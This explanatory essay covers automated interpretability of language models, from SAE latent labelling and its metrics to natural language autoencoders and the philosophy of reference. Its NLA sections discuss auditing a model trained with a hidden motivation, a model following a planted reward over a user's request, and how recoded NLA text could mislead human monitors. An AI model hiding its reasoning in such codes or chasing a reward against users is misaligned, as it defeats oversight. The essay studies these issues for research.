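Researchers at OpenAI automated labelling in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, and others soon applied the method to SAE latents. It has three steps:

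1. Run the network on a large collection of texts and keep those on which the latent fires most strongly.
2. Show these texts to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the judge, and test how well it predicts when the latent fires on new texts.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the last step. In detection, the judge decides which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values.

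For a small example of detection, take the latent A, which fired on a sentence about tides. Suppose its label is "text about the sea", and the judge gives these probabilities that A fires on eight new texts:

| Text | Does A fire? | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The sea rising and falling with the tides | Yes | 0.95 |
| Fishing boats going out to sea | Yes | 0.90 |
| A recipe with sea salt | Yes | 0.60 |
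| A singer in front of a sea of fans | Yes | 0.20 |
| A submarine deep in the Atlantic | No | 0.80 |
| Trout in a river | No | 0.30 |
| A tax return | No | 0.05 |
| A football result | No | 0.05 |

If we count any probability above 0.5 as a "yes", the judge is right about six of the eight texts. The AUC is a common score that needs no cut-off. It pairs every text that activates the latent with every text that doesn't, and gives the share of pairs in which the activating text has the higher probability. Of the 16 pairs here, the tides and the boats each rank higher in all four of theirs, the recipe in three and the singer in two, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5.

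The label "the word 'sea'" would have scored 1, because A fires on exactly the texts that contain the word. But without the singer and the submarine, "text about the sea" would also have scored 1. Few ordinary texts fit one label but not the other, so a random sample may not show which is better. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged this problem with their test, which could not distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something correlated with it.

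### Many latents with one label

A label can also be accurate without singling out one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 SAE features from two small language models that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels. About 82 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the labels supplied 6.65 on average, which left about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

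Some of this overlap is harmless. The "plural nouns" features came from both models and from many layers, so adding the location to the label would separate many of them. But ten features labeled "she" came from a single place in one model, as did nine labeled "he".

Detection tests each label against one latent at a time, so it can't show that a label fits two latents equally well. If two latents fire on the same test texts and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann proposes testing a label against similar latents. We take one text that activates latent A but not its neighbour B, and another that activates B but not A, and check whether the judge gives the first a higher probability of activating A. A label that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet tried this on a large set of labels.

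### Firing and effect

Most of the experts' labels describe what a feature fires on, but some, such as "promotes plural verbs", describe its effect on the model's output. Both kinds can be true of the same feature, which might fire on plural nouns and make a plural verb more likely to follow, but neither label implies the other. McCann cites earlier work in which labels that predicted firing well did not necessarily predict what happened when researchers changed the feature.

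To check a label of the second kind, we have to intervene on the network. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on the model Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature labelled "Texas" became active before it answered "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and activated one for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the labels, because a wrong label would probably have led us to predict the wrong answer. The features came from a second network trained to imitate Haiku, but the changed answer came from Haiku itself.

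### Reading the direction

Labels based on example texts depend on which texts the researchers collected. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, instead train a language model to write a label from the latent's decoder direction $v$. They give it a fixed prompt and add the direction to its activation vectors at several token positions:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

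Here $n$ is the average length of the vectors at those positions, and $\alpha$, usually 0.2, sets the strength. The layers above this point learn to turn the altered vectors into a label. The training data are up to 48,000 direction-label pairs from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features.

The best version used layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B. On latents it had not seen in training, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52 to 56 per cent of two broad samples, and for 80.5 per cent of latents near the start of the dictionary, which the SAE's training had prioritised. Without the extra training, the model agreed on less than 3 per cent. The trained model's labels also agreed for 57 to 66 per cent of latents from another SAE for the same layer. When Meng and colleagues added together the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", the model wrote "love of coffee".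 They selected this example, but it suggests the model had learned more than a list of labels.

Agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't show that a label is correct, since Neuronpedia's labels come from example texts. For one latent, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new label was "forever". The latent's strongest token was always "forever", so the new label was probably better.

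SAEVerbalizer also receives the same input for two latents that share a decoder direction but fire on different texts, so it has no basis for labeling them differently.

The model in *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also reads the latent's direction, but its training tests the labels it produces. Another language model writes new texts to fit each label, and part of the reward depends on how strongly these texts activate the latent. Neuronpedia described one latent in Gemma-2-9B as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about HTML written from this label did not activate the latent at all. SAEExplainer's label mentioned the programming language Dart, and a text written from it activated the latent more strongly than any recorded example.

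One test measures whether texts written from a label activate the latent. For two layers of this model, Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21 and 28 out of 100 on this test, and SAEExplainer's labels scored 46 and 55. Some improvement was likely, because SAEExplainer's training rewarded much the same thing. Its labels also described the latents' effects on the output better, scoring 71 and 72 compared with 63 and 57 for the default labels, although the training had not rewarded this.

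### The same sentences in Serbian

If a latent's label is "Olympic athletes", we would expect it to fire on sentences about Olympic athletes in any language the model understands. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic scripts. A fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss, so the script can change while the words stay the same.

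The study used 300 sentences from news, travel and children's texts, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each sentence also had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected. Karne ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B and used an SAE with 16,384 latents for every layer to record which latents fired on the last token. As with codes earlier, the overlap between two texts is the share of their active latents that they have in common.

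Changing only the script of a Serbian sentence gave an average overlap of 0.73 between the sets of active latents. Paraphrasing an English sentence gave 0.63, and changing the language from Serbian to Russian, with both in Cyrillic, gave 0.50. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it differ in words, language and script, but their overlap was still 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each text activates 15 latents, the paraphrases share about eight, while unrelated sentences share three or four. In the lower-middle layers, the overlap reached 0.57. Many latents therefore respond to something that translation preserves. A Llama model with different SAEs showed a similar pattern.

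Karne then selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content instead of spelling or grammar. The table shows how often these latents failed to fire on other versions of the sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
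| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents failed to fire on Serbian sentences 30.1 per cent of the time on average, about four times as often as on English paraphrases. An "Olympic athletes" latent fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The languages ranked in the same order in smaller Gemma models.

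The factor of four probably overstates the difference between languages. Karne chose latents that had already fired on the English and Russian versions, which gave those languages an advantage, and says the Serbian rates are upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. At layer 16 the latents missed both about equally often, but at layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. The sentences mean the same, so meaning can't explain the gap. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

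The results were almost the same when Karne included latents whose labels did not describe content, so the misses depend on how the latents fire, regardless of their labels. The label "Olympic athletes" can accurately summarize the English examples without indicating that the latent is less reliable in Serbian. When the latent doesn't fire, the feature isn't necessarily absent. The network may still represent athletes when it processes Cyrillic text, but in a way that activates a more general latent or leaves this one just below its threshold.

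### Labels for an untrained network

Korznikov and colleagues found that labels for partly random SAEs can score well. Heap and colleagues studied SAEs trained normally on networks that had learned nothing. They compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions that had random weights. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

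In many settings, especially with larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated, and scores fell to about chance. The scoring method could therefore detect when firing had no connection to the text, but not reliably whether the network had learned anything.

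Latents from the random networks tended to be simple. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and the layers above may preserve enough of the differences for an SAE to find a latent for a particular word. Such a latent is easy to label accurately. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed lower and did not rise in this way.

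A score of 0.95 for the label "the word 'sea'" is therefore good evidence that the latent will fire on new text containing that word, at least if the text resembles the test texts. The latent could still have the same score if the network were untrained, if thirty other latents also fired on "sea", or if removing it didn't change the output. Comparing trained and random networks tests the first possibility, comparing neighbouring latents tests the second, and intervening on the latent tests the third.

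### Describing a whole activation vector

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an entire activation vector in a few short paragraphs, so nobody has to divide it into latents first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a text $z$. Another, the reconstructor $R$, reads only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average error

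$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation vector in place of a word. The researchers therefore first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read texts and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the descriptions. During the main training, they also penalised the verbalizer for writing too differently from how it wrote after this first stage.

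The first stage alone explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activation vectors, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The texts also became more useful for inferring known facts about the input, such as a user's occupation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor tried to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent with other tools.

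However, NLAs often invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. False claims related to the topic also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims, perhaps because they pointed the reconstructor to roughly the right region of activation space.

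With more training, the rate of inventions stayed about the same for the Claude models, and *Understanding Confabulation* found that it rose with reconstruction accuracy in three open models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by extending the method in several ways, such as using activations from more than one layer and position. But they found that long training could make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

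### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions to check whether NLA texts describe something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA text mentioned a rabbit.

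The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

With a scaled copy of $\Delta$ added to the activation vector at the line break, the model ended its line in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation vector with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme in this model.

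The edit shows that the reconstructor turned the changed wording into a direction that affected the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had been planning to write "rabbit", because a direction associated with "mouse" might promote that word anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told the model in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and added the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention them.

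Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the direction may just carry the content of the edit, so that the model responds as it would to a prompt about penalties. So the experiment shows that this part of the activation vector affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

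### Swapping the words

The reconstruction error does not depend on what the words in an NLA text ordinarily mean. Suppose we change the verbalizer to swap the words "sea" and "desert" in everything it writes, and change the reconstructor to swap them back before reading the text. Every activation vector would have the same reconstruction as before, but a person reading the text would think that a vector from a passage about tides was about a desert.

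Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for any recoding $\sigma$ that turns different texts into different texts and can be reversed. If the new verbalizer applies $\sigma$ after $V$, and the new reconstructor applies $\sigma^{-1}$ before $R$, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

Any score that depends only on converting a vector to text and back is the same for both pairs. The recoding could even turn every text into a string of meaningless symbols. This argument resembles the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument about reference in human language.

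So something other than the reconstruction error must keep NLA texts readable. In early experiments without the first training stage, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. After that stage, the verbalizer associates passages about tides with the word "sea", and the penalty for drifting from this starting point discourages it from swapping "sea" and "desert". But both the association and the penalty's effect depend on the descriptions that Claude wrote. If those descriptions had swapped the two words throughout, the penalty would have helped to preserve the swap.

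Zhang and Turner did something similar in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, where they trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that started from implausible descriptions. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with ordinary descriptions, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible at the end. Text that would badly mislead a reader can therefore give nearly the same reconstruction accuracy, although this was not an exact recoding. The ordinary NLA's share of plausible statements also fell during training, from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

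Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing NLA texts, reordering their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information did not depend on the exact wording. This is good evidence against codes based on spelling or word order. These tests would not necessarily reveal swapped meanings, because if "desert" stood for something else, its French translation "désert" could too. Comparing the texts with the passages the model was processing would reveal a swap, and by that test the themes are usually right.

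Automatic labels for SAE latents are better protected against recoding. The judge was not trained with the model that writes the labels, and it reads them as ordinary English. If "sea" and "desert" were swapped in every label, the judge would predict that the wrong latents fire on texts about tides, and the scores would fall.

### Identifying and describing

An NLA text can use words in their ordinary senses and still be a poor explanation. Šekrst and Geld imagine one that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, the text would score just as high without the claim about the model's decision. A text with a false claim about the decision could also score equally well if the claim moved the reconstruction no further from the target.

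Denamganaï tested whether NLA texts help a reader choose between true and false accounts of a conversation. The test used about 95 conversations with each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two details. Readers then ranked the accounts. The results are gains over the same reader's performance with unrelated evidence, on a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect ranking.

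The NLA texts were good enough to show which conversation an account came from. But when a language model used them to choose between the true account and altered versions of it, it gained only 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100 per cent when it used the conversation itself. A private code probably wasn't the main cause of the low gains, because a reconstructor from Gemma's NLA, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, did no worse with Qwen's texts than Qwen's own reconstructor did.

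In these tests, a reader could always check the conversation instead. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether readers could tell if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which they could not determine from the conversation. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple linear classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activation vectors, but the NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little information about its influence from them.

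## Whether a feature's relations fix what it refers to

Suppose we had measured everything inside a network: when each feature fires, which way it points, how it affects later layers and how it relates to every other feature. We still might not know what the features refer to. A similar doubt about the words in NLA texts came up in the recoding argument. The mathematician Max Newman raised it about scientific knowledge in 1928, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam later raised it about language in general. Both argued that relations alone do almost nothing to fix what something refers to.

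### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world. On this view, we can't know what the relations between physical things are like in themselves, but we can know their pattern, because it matches the pattern of our perceptions. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about the physical world, because the members of any collection of the right size stand in some relation that has that pattern.

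For example, suppose feature A often fires just before B, and B often fires just before C, but no other pair does this. Now take a spoon, the Moon and the city of Lima. Let $R$ be the relation that holds from the spoon to the Moon and from the Moon to Lima, and in no other case. $R$ has the same pattern as "often fires just before". $R$ counts as a relation because in logic any set of ordered pairs does. Three things form nine ordered pairs, so there are $2^9 = 512$ such relations on them, including one for every possible pattern. So the claim that A, B and C represent three things standing in *some* relation with this pattern is true as long as three things exist.

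Measuring the relations between features in more detail doesn't fix what the features refer to. We could make any four objects match the table of cosines for our earlier features A to D by stipulating a degree of "similarity" for each pair.

Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. He said he had always assumed some direct connection between perceptions and the physical world, so he had not really meant that we know only the physical world's structure.

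The objection works only if we leave the relation unspecified, and researchers usually specify it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activation vectors for colour words with a standard colour space, where distance reflects how different two colours look. The match was modest but statistically significant. It was a real discovery because the researchers had chosen both the relation and which word went with which colour in advance, and the match could have failed.

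It doesn't follow that the models represent colours. People use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a network that learned only how people use the words would also match the colours to some extent. As Williams points out, we still need to find out which of these structures the network relies on.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Newman's objection concerns the claim that some suitable relation exists, while Putnam's argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) is about a language whose names and predicates already have an interpretation. He argued that we can't work out what the words refer to just from knowing which sentences are true.

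Suppose a world contains only the Sun and the Moon, and a language has two names, "Sol" and "Luna", and two predicates, "glows" (gives off its own light) and "outweighs". The table shows the usual interpretation and one that swaps the Sun and the Moon everywhere.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Sol" refers to | the Sun | the Moon |
| "Luna" refers to | the Moon | the Sun |
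| "glows" is true of | the Sun | the Moon |
| "outweighs" holds from | the Sun to the Moon | the Moon to the Sun |

"Sol glows" is true on both the usual and the permuted interpretation. On the usual one, "Sol" refers to the Sun and "glows" is true of the Sun. On the permuted one, "Sol" refers to the Moon and "glows" is true of the Moon. "Sol outweighs Luna" is also true on both, while "Luna glows" and "Luna outweighs Sol" are false on both.

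The same construction works for any number of things. Let $I$ be the usual interpretation and $\pi$ any one-to-one reshuffling of the things in the world. For every name $n$, one-place predicate $P$ and two-place predicate $R$, define

$$I'(n) = \pi(I(n)), \qquad I'(P) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(P)\}, \qquad I'(R) = \{(\pi(x), \pi(y)) : (x, y) \in I(R)\}.$$

By definition, $P$ is true of $\pi(x)$ on the new interpretation exactly when it is true of $x$ on the old one, and similarly for $R$. So the simplest sentences keep their truth values, and so do more complex ones, by the same steps as in the earlier proof about automorphisms.

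But Putnam's argument requires much less than an automorphism. No automorphism exchanges the Sun and the Moon, since only the Sun glows. Putnam's construction reinterprets the predicates to match the reshuffled things, so any reshuffling keeps the same sentences true. The Sun and the Moon are absolutely discernible, and we can easily single each one out, but the true sentences still don't determine which one "Sol" names.

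On the permuted interpretation, "glows" means something like "gives off no light of its own", and "outweighs" means "weighs less than". The Moon doesn't glow in the usual English sense, but that is no objection, because the word doesn't have that sense here. Putnam also applied the construction to every possible situation, so that each sentence keeps its truth value in all of them. In his best-known example, he reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that it refers to cherries and trees.

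W. V. Quine had reached a similar conclusion. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could refer to rabbits, to attached parts of rabbits or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing doesn't distinguish them. Quine later called this the inscrutability of reference and held that there is no fact about which of them the word refers to until we choose a way of translating the language.

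We can do the same with features. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some language models get from a country to its capital by adding roughly the same vector each time, although Williams notes that inserting this vector by hand had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. We would naturally interpret one feature as standing for France, another for Paris, and the added vector for the relation between a country and its capital. But we could also exchange Paris and Oslo in this interpretation, so that the "Paris" feature stands for Oslo and the vector stands for a relation that links France with Oslo, Norway with Paris, and every other country with its capital. The network is unchanged, so all its internal relations fit both interpretations.

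### Natural properties

A relation that links France with Oslo looks contrived, and David Lewis argued in two papers from 1983 and 1984 that this counts against it. Some properties, such as mass and charge, mark real similarities between things, while others group things almost arbitrarily. Lewis called the first kind natural, and held that the correct interpretation of a language best combines fitting how people use it with assigning natural properties to its predicates. This also answers Newman, because the relation between the spoon, the Moon and Lima is highly unnatural.

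On Lewis's view, people can still talk about arbitrary lists even though naturalness helps fix reference, because a strong enough pattern of use can outweigh naturalness. The view has more difficulty with ties, where two interpretations are equally natural. In the world of the Sun and the Moon, "outweighs" means "weighs less than" under the permuted interpretation, and that relation is just as natural. With more objects, a reshuffling usually requires much stranger predicates, so exact ties become rare.

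However, the interpretations that researchers must choose between for a feature are seldom strange. Latent A, which fires on the word "sea", might stand for the sea, for salt water or for the word itself. Lewis suggested measuring naturalness by the length of a definition in terms of fundamental physical properties. Definitions of the sea and of an English word would both be very long, and nobody knows which would be shorter. Naturalness therefore gives us a reason to reject Lima and the spoon, but it gives little help in choosing between the sea and the word "sea".

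### Causes and "just more theory"

Another reply is that "Sol" refers to the Sun because the Sun, not the Moon, led people to introduce the name. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "'Sol' refers to the thing that led people to use 'Sol'" to everything else we believe, we can apply the permutation to its interpretation too. "Refers" and "led" then get new interpretations on which the sentence is still true, and "Sol" still refers to the Moon.

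Lewis and others replied that Putnam had misunderstood the proposal. According to a causal theory, reference depends on causation itself, not on the truth of a sentence about causation. Similarly, a rope holds a boat to the dock whether or not anyone describes it, and it would still hold the boat if the word "rope" changed its meaning.

This reply seems right, especially for a network, which we study from outside in a language we already speak. We can ask whether seas or deserts led to the texts that activate a latent, using "sea" and "desert" in their ordinary senses. If Putnam's argument showed that our own words had no definite reference, that would be a problem for every science equally, not a special problem about features. The argument does imply that we have to look at how the network is related to the world, as well as at relations inside it.

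But a feature has too many causal relations for causation alone to fix what it refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of smoke, which carries information about fire but doesn't represent fire unless some system uses it that way. The causes of latent A's firing include the token "sea", the writer who typed it, the writer's memories and perhaps the sea itself. We need some reason to pick one of these as what the latent refers to.

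Correlations are even more common. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) says that a group of neurons denotes a property if a classifier can detect the property from their activations well enough. On this definition, one group can denote many properties, so the definition doesn't determine which of them the group stands for. The classifier's accuracy also has to be compared with a good baseline. In a network trained on chess positions, a linear classifier could tell whether White had more material 77 per cent of the time, but always answering "yes" would have been right for 76 per cent of the positions.

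### Functions from selection and training

Many theories of content therefore include history as a factor in what a state represents. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because they did. Detecting edges is their function, so if one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. A purely causal theory has trouble allowing for such errors because of the disjunction problem.

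Williams discusses the common example of frogs, which snap at small dark things that fly past. The habit survived because these things were usually flies, so a frog that snaps at a flying pellet has made a mistake. This history rules out permuted interpretations, since cherries played no part in keeping frogs alive. But the flies were also food, and both descriptions explain why the habit survived, so it's unclear from this history whether the frog represents flies or food.

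For a language model, the relevant history is its training. In the first stage, the size of each correction depends on how well the model predicted the next token. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most go on writing "Warsaw". A model that then completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but it would have succeeded if its only task were to predict what people write.

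Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. People judge the answers partly on whether they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of stating facts about the world, so a false answer is a failure to perform that function. Williams largely agrees.

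One difficulty is that people can reward only what they believe to be true, so those who hadn't heard about Kraków would approve of "Warsaw". "Say what is true" and "say what the judges believe" explain the rewards almost equally well, just as "flies" and "food" both explain the frog's habit. Some kinds of training avoid this problem by using feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests.

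The function of a whole model also doesn't determine what its features do. Williams points out that a model trained only to predict text might identify a country's true capital, then change its answer if the text seems to come from someone bad at geography. Or it might rely on which country and city names tend to occur together, without representing capitals.

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using cases in which the two structures differ. One such case is Australia, where a model may well associate the country's name more strongly with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers would adjust the activation vectors to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the word statistics more closely. If the first change improved the model's performance more, this would be evidence that the model uses a correspondence with the capitals. Researchers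 should measure performance by how well the model predicts text if it was trained only on text, and by how many of its answers are true if people rewarded it for truthful answers.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran roughly half of this experiment, with locations instead of capitals. They found directions in two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they moved the activation vectors for cities away from their correct positions, the models became much worse at naming the country a city was in. Moving the vectors closer to them helped only slightly. This is good evidence that the models use these directions. But as Williams notes, the researchers didn't make the corresponding change for word statistics, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

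### Tokens as anchors

Putnam's argument treats every word as open to reinterpretation. But a language model's inputs and outputs are tokens, and everyone can agree on which tokens went in and which came out without interpreting them. Tokens need not be meaningful units. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that GPT-3 treats "940" as one token but splits "941" into "9" and "41".

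We couldn't tell features C and D apart by their firing rates and cosines. Suppose we learn that C fires on the token "sea" and makes "waves" more likely, while D fires on "desert" and makes "sand" more likely. If a permutation has to leave every token where it is, we can no longer swap the features, because C doesn't fire on "desert". We can also use tokens to identify features that have no direct connection to them. For example, a feature in a later layer might be the only one that C and D both activate.

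Lewis used the same method to define a theory's terms. He defined several unknown terms at once, by their relations to each other and to terms we already understand (Butterfield and Gomes, 2020, *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*). For example, we can't define the belief that it is raining just by the tendency to take an umbrella, because someone who holds the belief will take one only if they also want to stay dry. So we define the belief and the desire together, and treat "rain" and "umbrella" as already understood. With features, the tokens are what we already understand. The method works only if exactly one set of features fits the description, so it would fail for two exact copies of the same latent.

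We can also use tokens to answer Newman's objection, at least for relations between features and text. We can't stipulate which tokens activate a feature, so we learn much more from a claim about which ones do than just how many features there are.

In addition, they limit what a feature can track. If a model receives only text, then the activation $F$ of a feature depends only on the text $T$. The state of the world, $W$, can make a difference to $F$ only by making a difference to $T$. It follows that

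$$I(F; W) \le I(T; W),$$

where $I$ is the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. A feature can't track whether the writer has ever seen the sea, for example, unless this affects what the writer puts on the page. Two situations that lead to the same text always produce the same activation.

None of this determines what the tokens refer to. We can keep the three-letter string "sea" and reinterpret it as a word for deserts, adjusting the meanings of all the other words to match. Every activation and prediction stays the same. We can identify C as the feature that fires on "sea", but we can't tell from this whether C is about seas, deserts or the word itself.

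Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth thought experiment leads to the same conclusion without a contrived interpretation. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have written exactly the same texts about "water". Most philosophers accept that the word would still have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

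Suppose we train one network on the texts from each planet, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The two networks will have identical weights and features. If they inherit the reference of "water" from the people who wrote the texts, they refer to different things even though their internal relations and their relations to tokens are exactly the same.

Adding images and other data to a network's training would further limit what its features could refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. This network would have far more information about the world than a language model, and far fewer interpretations would fit its features. But its inputs would still be recordings, and they argue that linking words to recorded sights and sounds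 connects one kind of representation to another, which doesn't by itself explain how either comes to be about things in the world.

### Meaning without reference

Much of the recent debate about language models responds to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually replies in place of one islander. It has never encountered a coconut, so it seems to have no idea what "coconut" refers to. Researchers disagree about whether this applies to language models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

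Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that meaning doesn't depend on reference. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning, although no such machine can exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or consist of a barcode. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part of those relations.

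Piantadosi and Hill judge whether a model's internal states have meaning by how those states relate to each other. They think we can't rule meaning in or out by looking at the training data or the architecture. One of their examples is that researchers can translate between languages by aligning the geometry of word vectors, without knowing in advance which words have the same meaning.

Permuting what the words refer to leaves all the relations between concepts unchanged, so Putnam's argument is no objection to this kind of meaning. But it does apply to Piantadosi and Hill's further claim that having the right relations allows one to determine reference, unless some of the concepts already have a reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly ask what could select one coherent network of representations as the right one for our world, given that indefinitely many are possible.

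*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the more sceptical view that even "and" means nothing when a language model produces it, although conceptual role is most plausible as an account of such words, whose meaning may consist entirely in rules of inference. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more willing to make an exception for logical words. This seems more reasonable, because "and" doesn't refer to a thing that we could exchange for another, and it contributes the same thing to a sentence on every permuted interpretation.

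### Reference through other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference, but argue that language models' words may get their reference from us. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could appear. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace its letters. In the other, it is a text message from Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and that sentence was mistaken.

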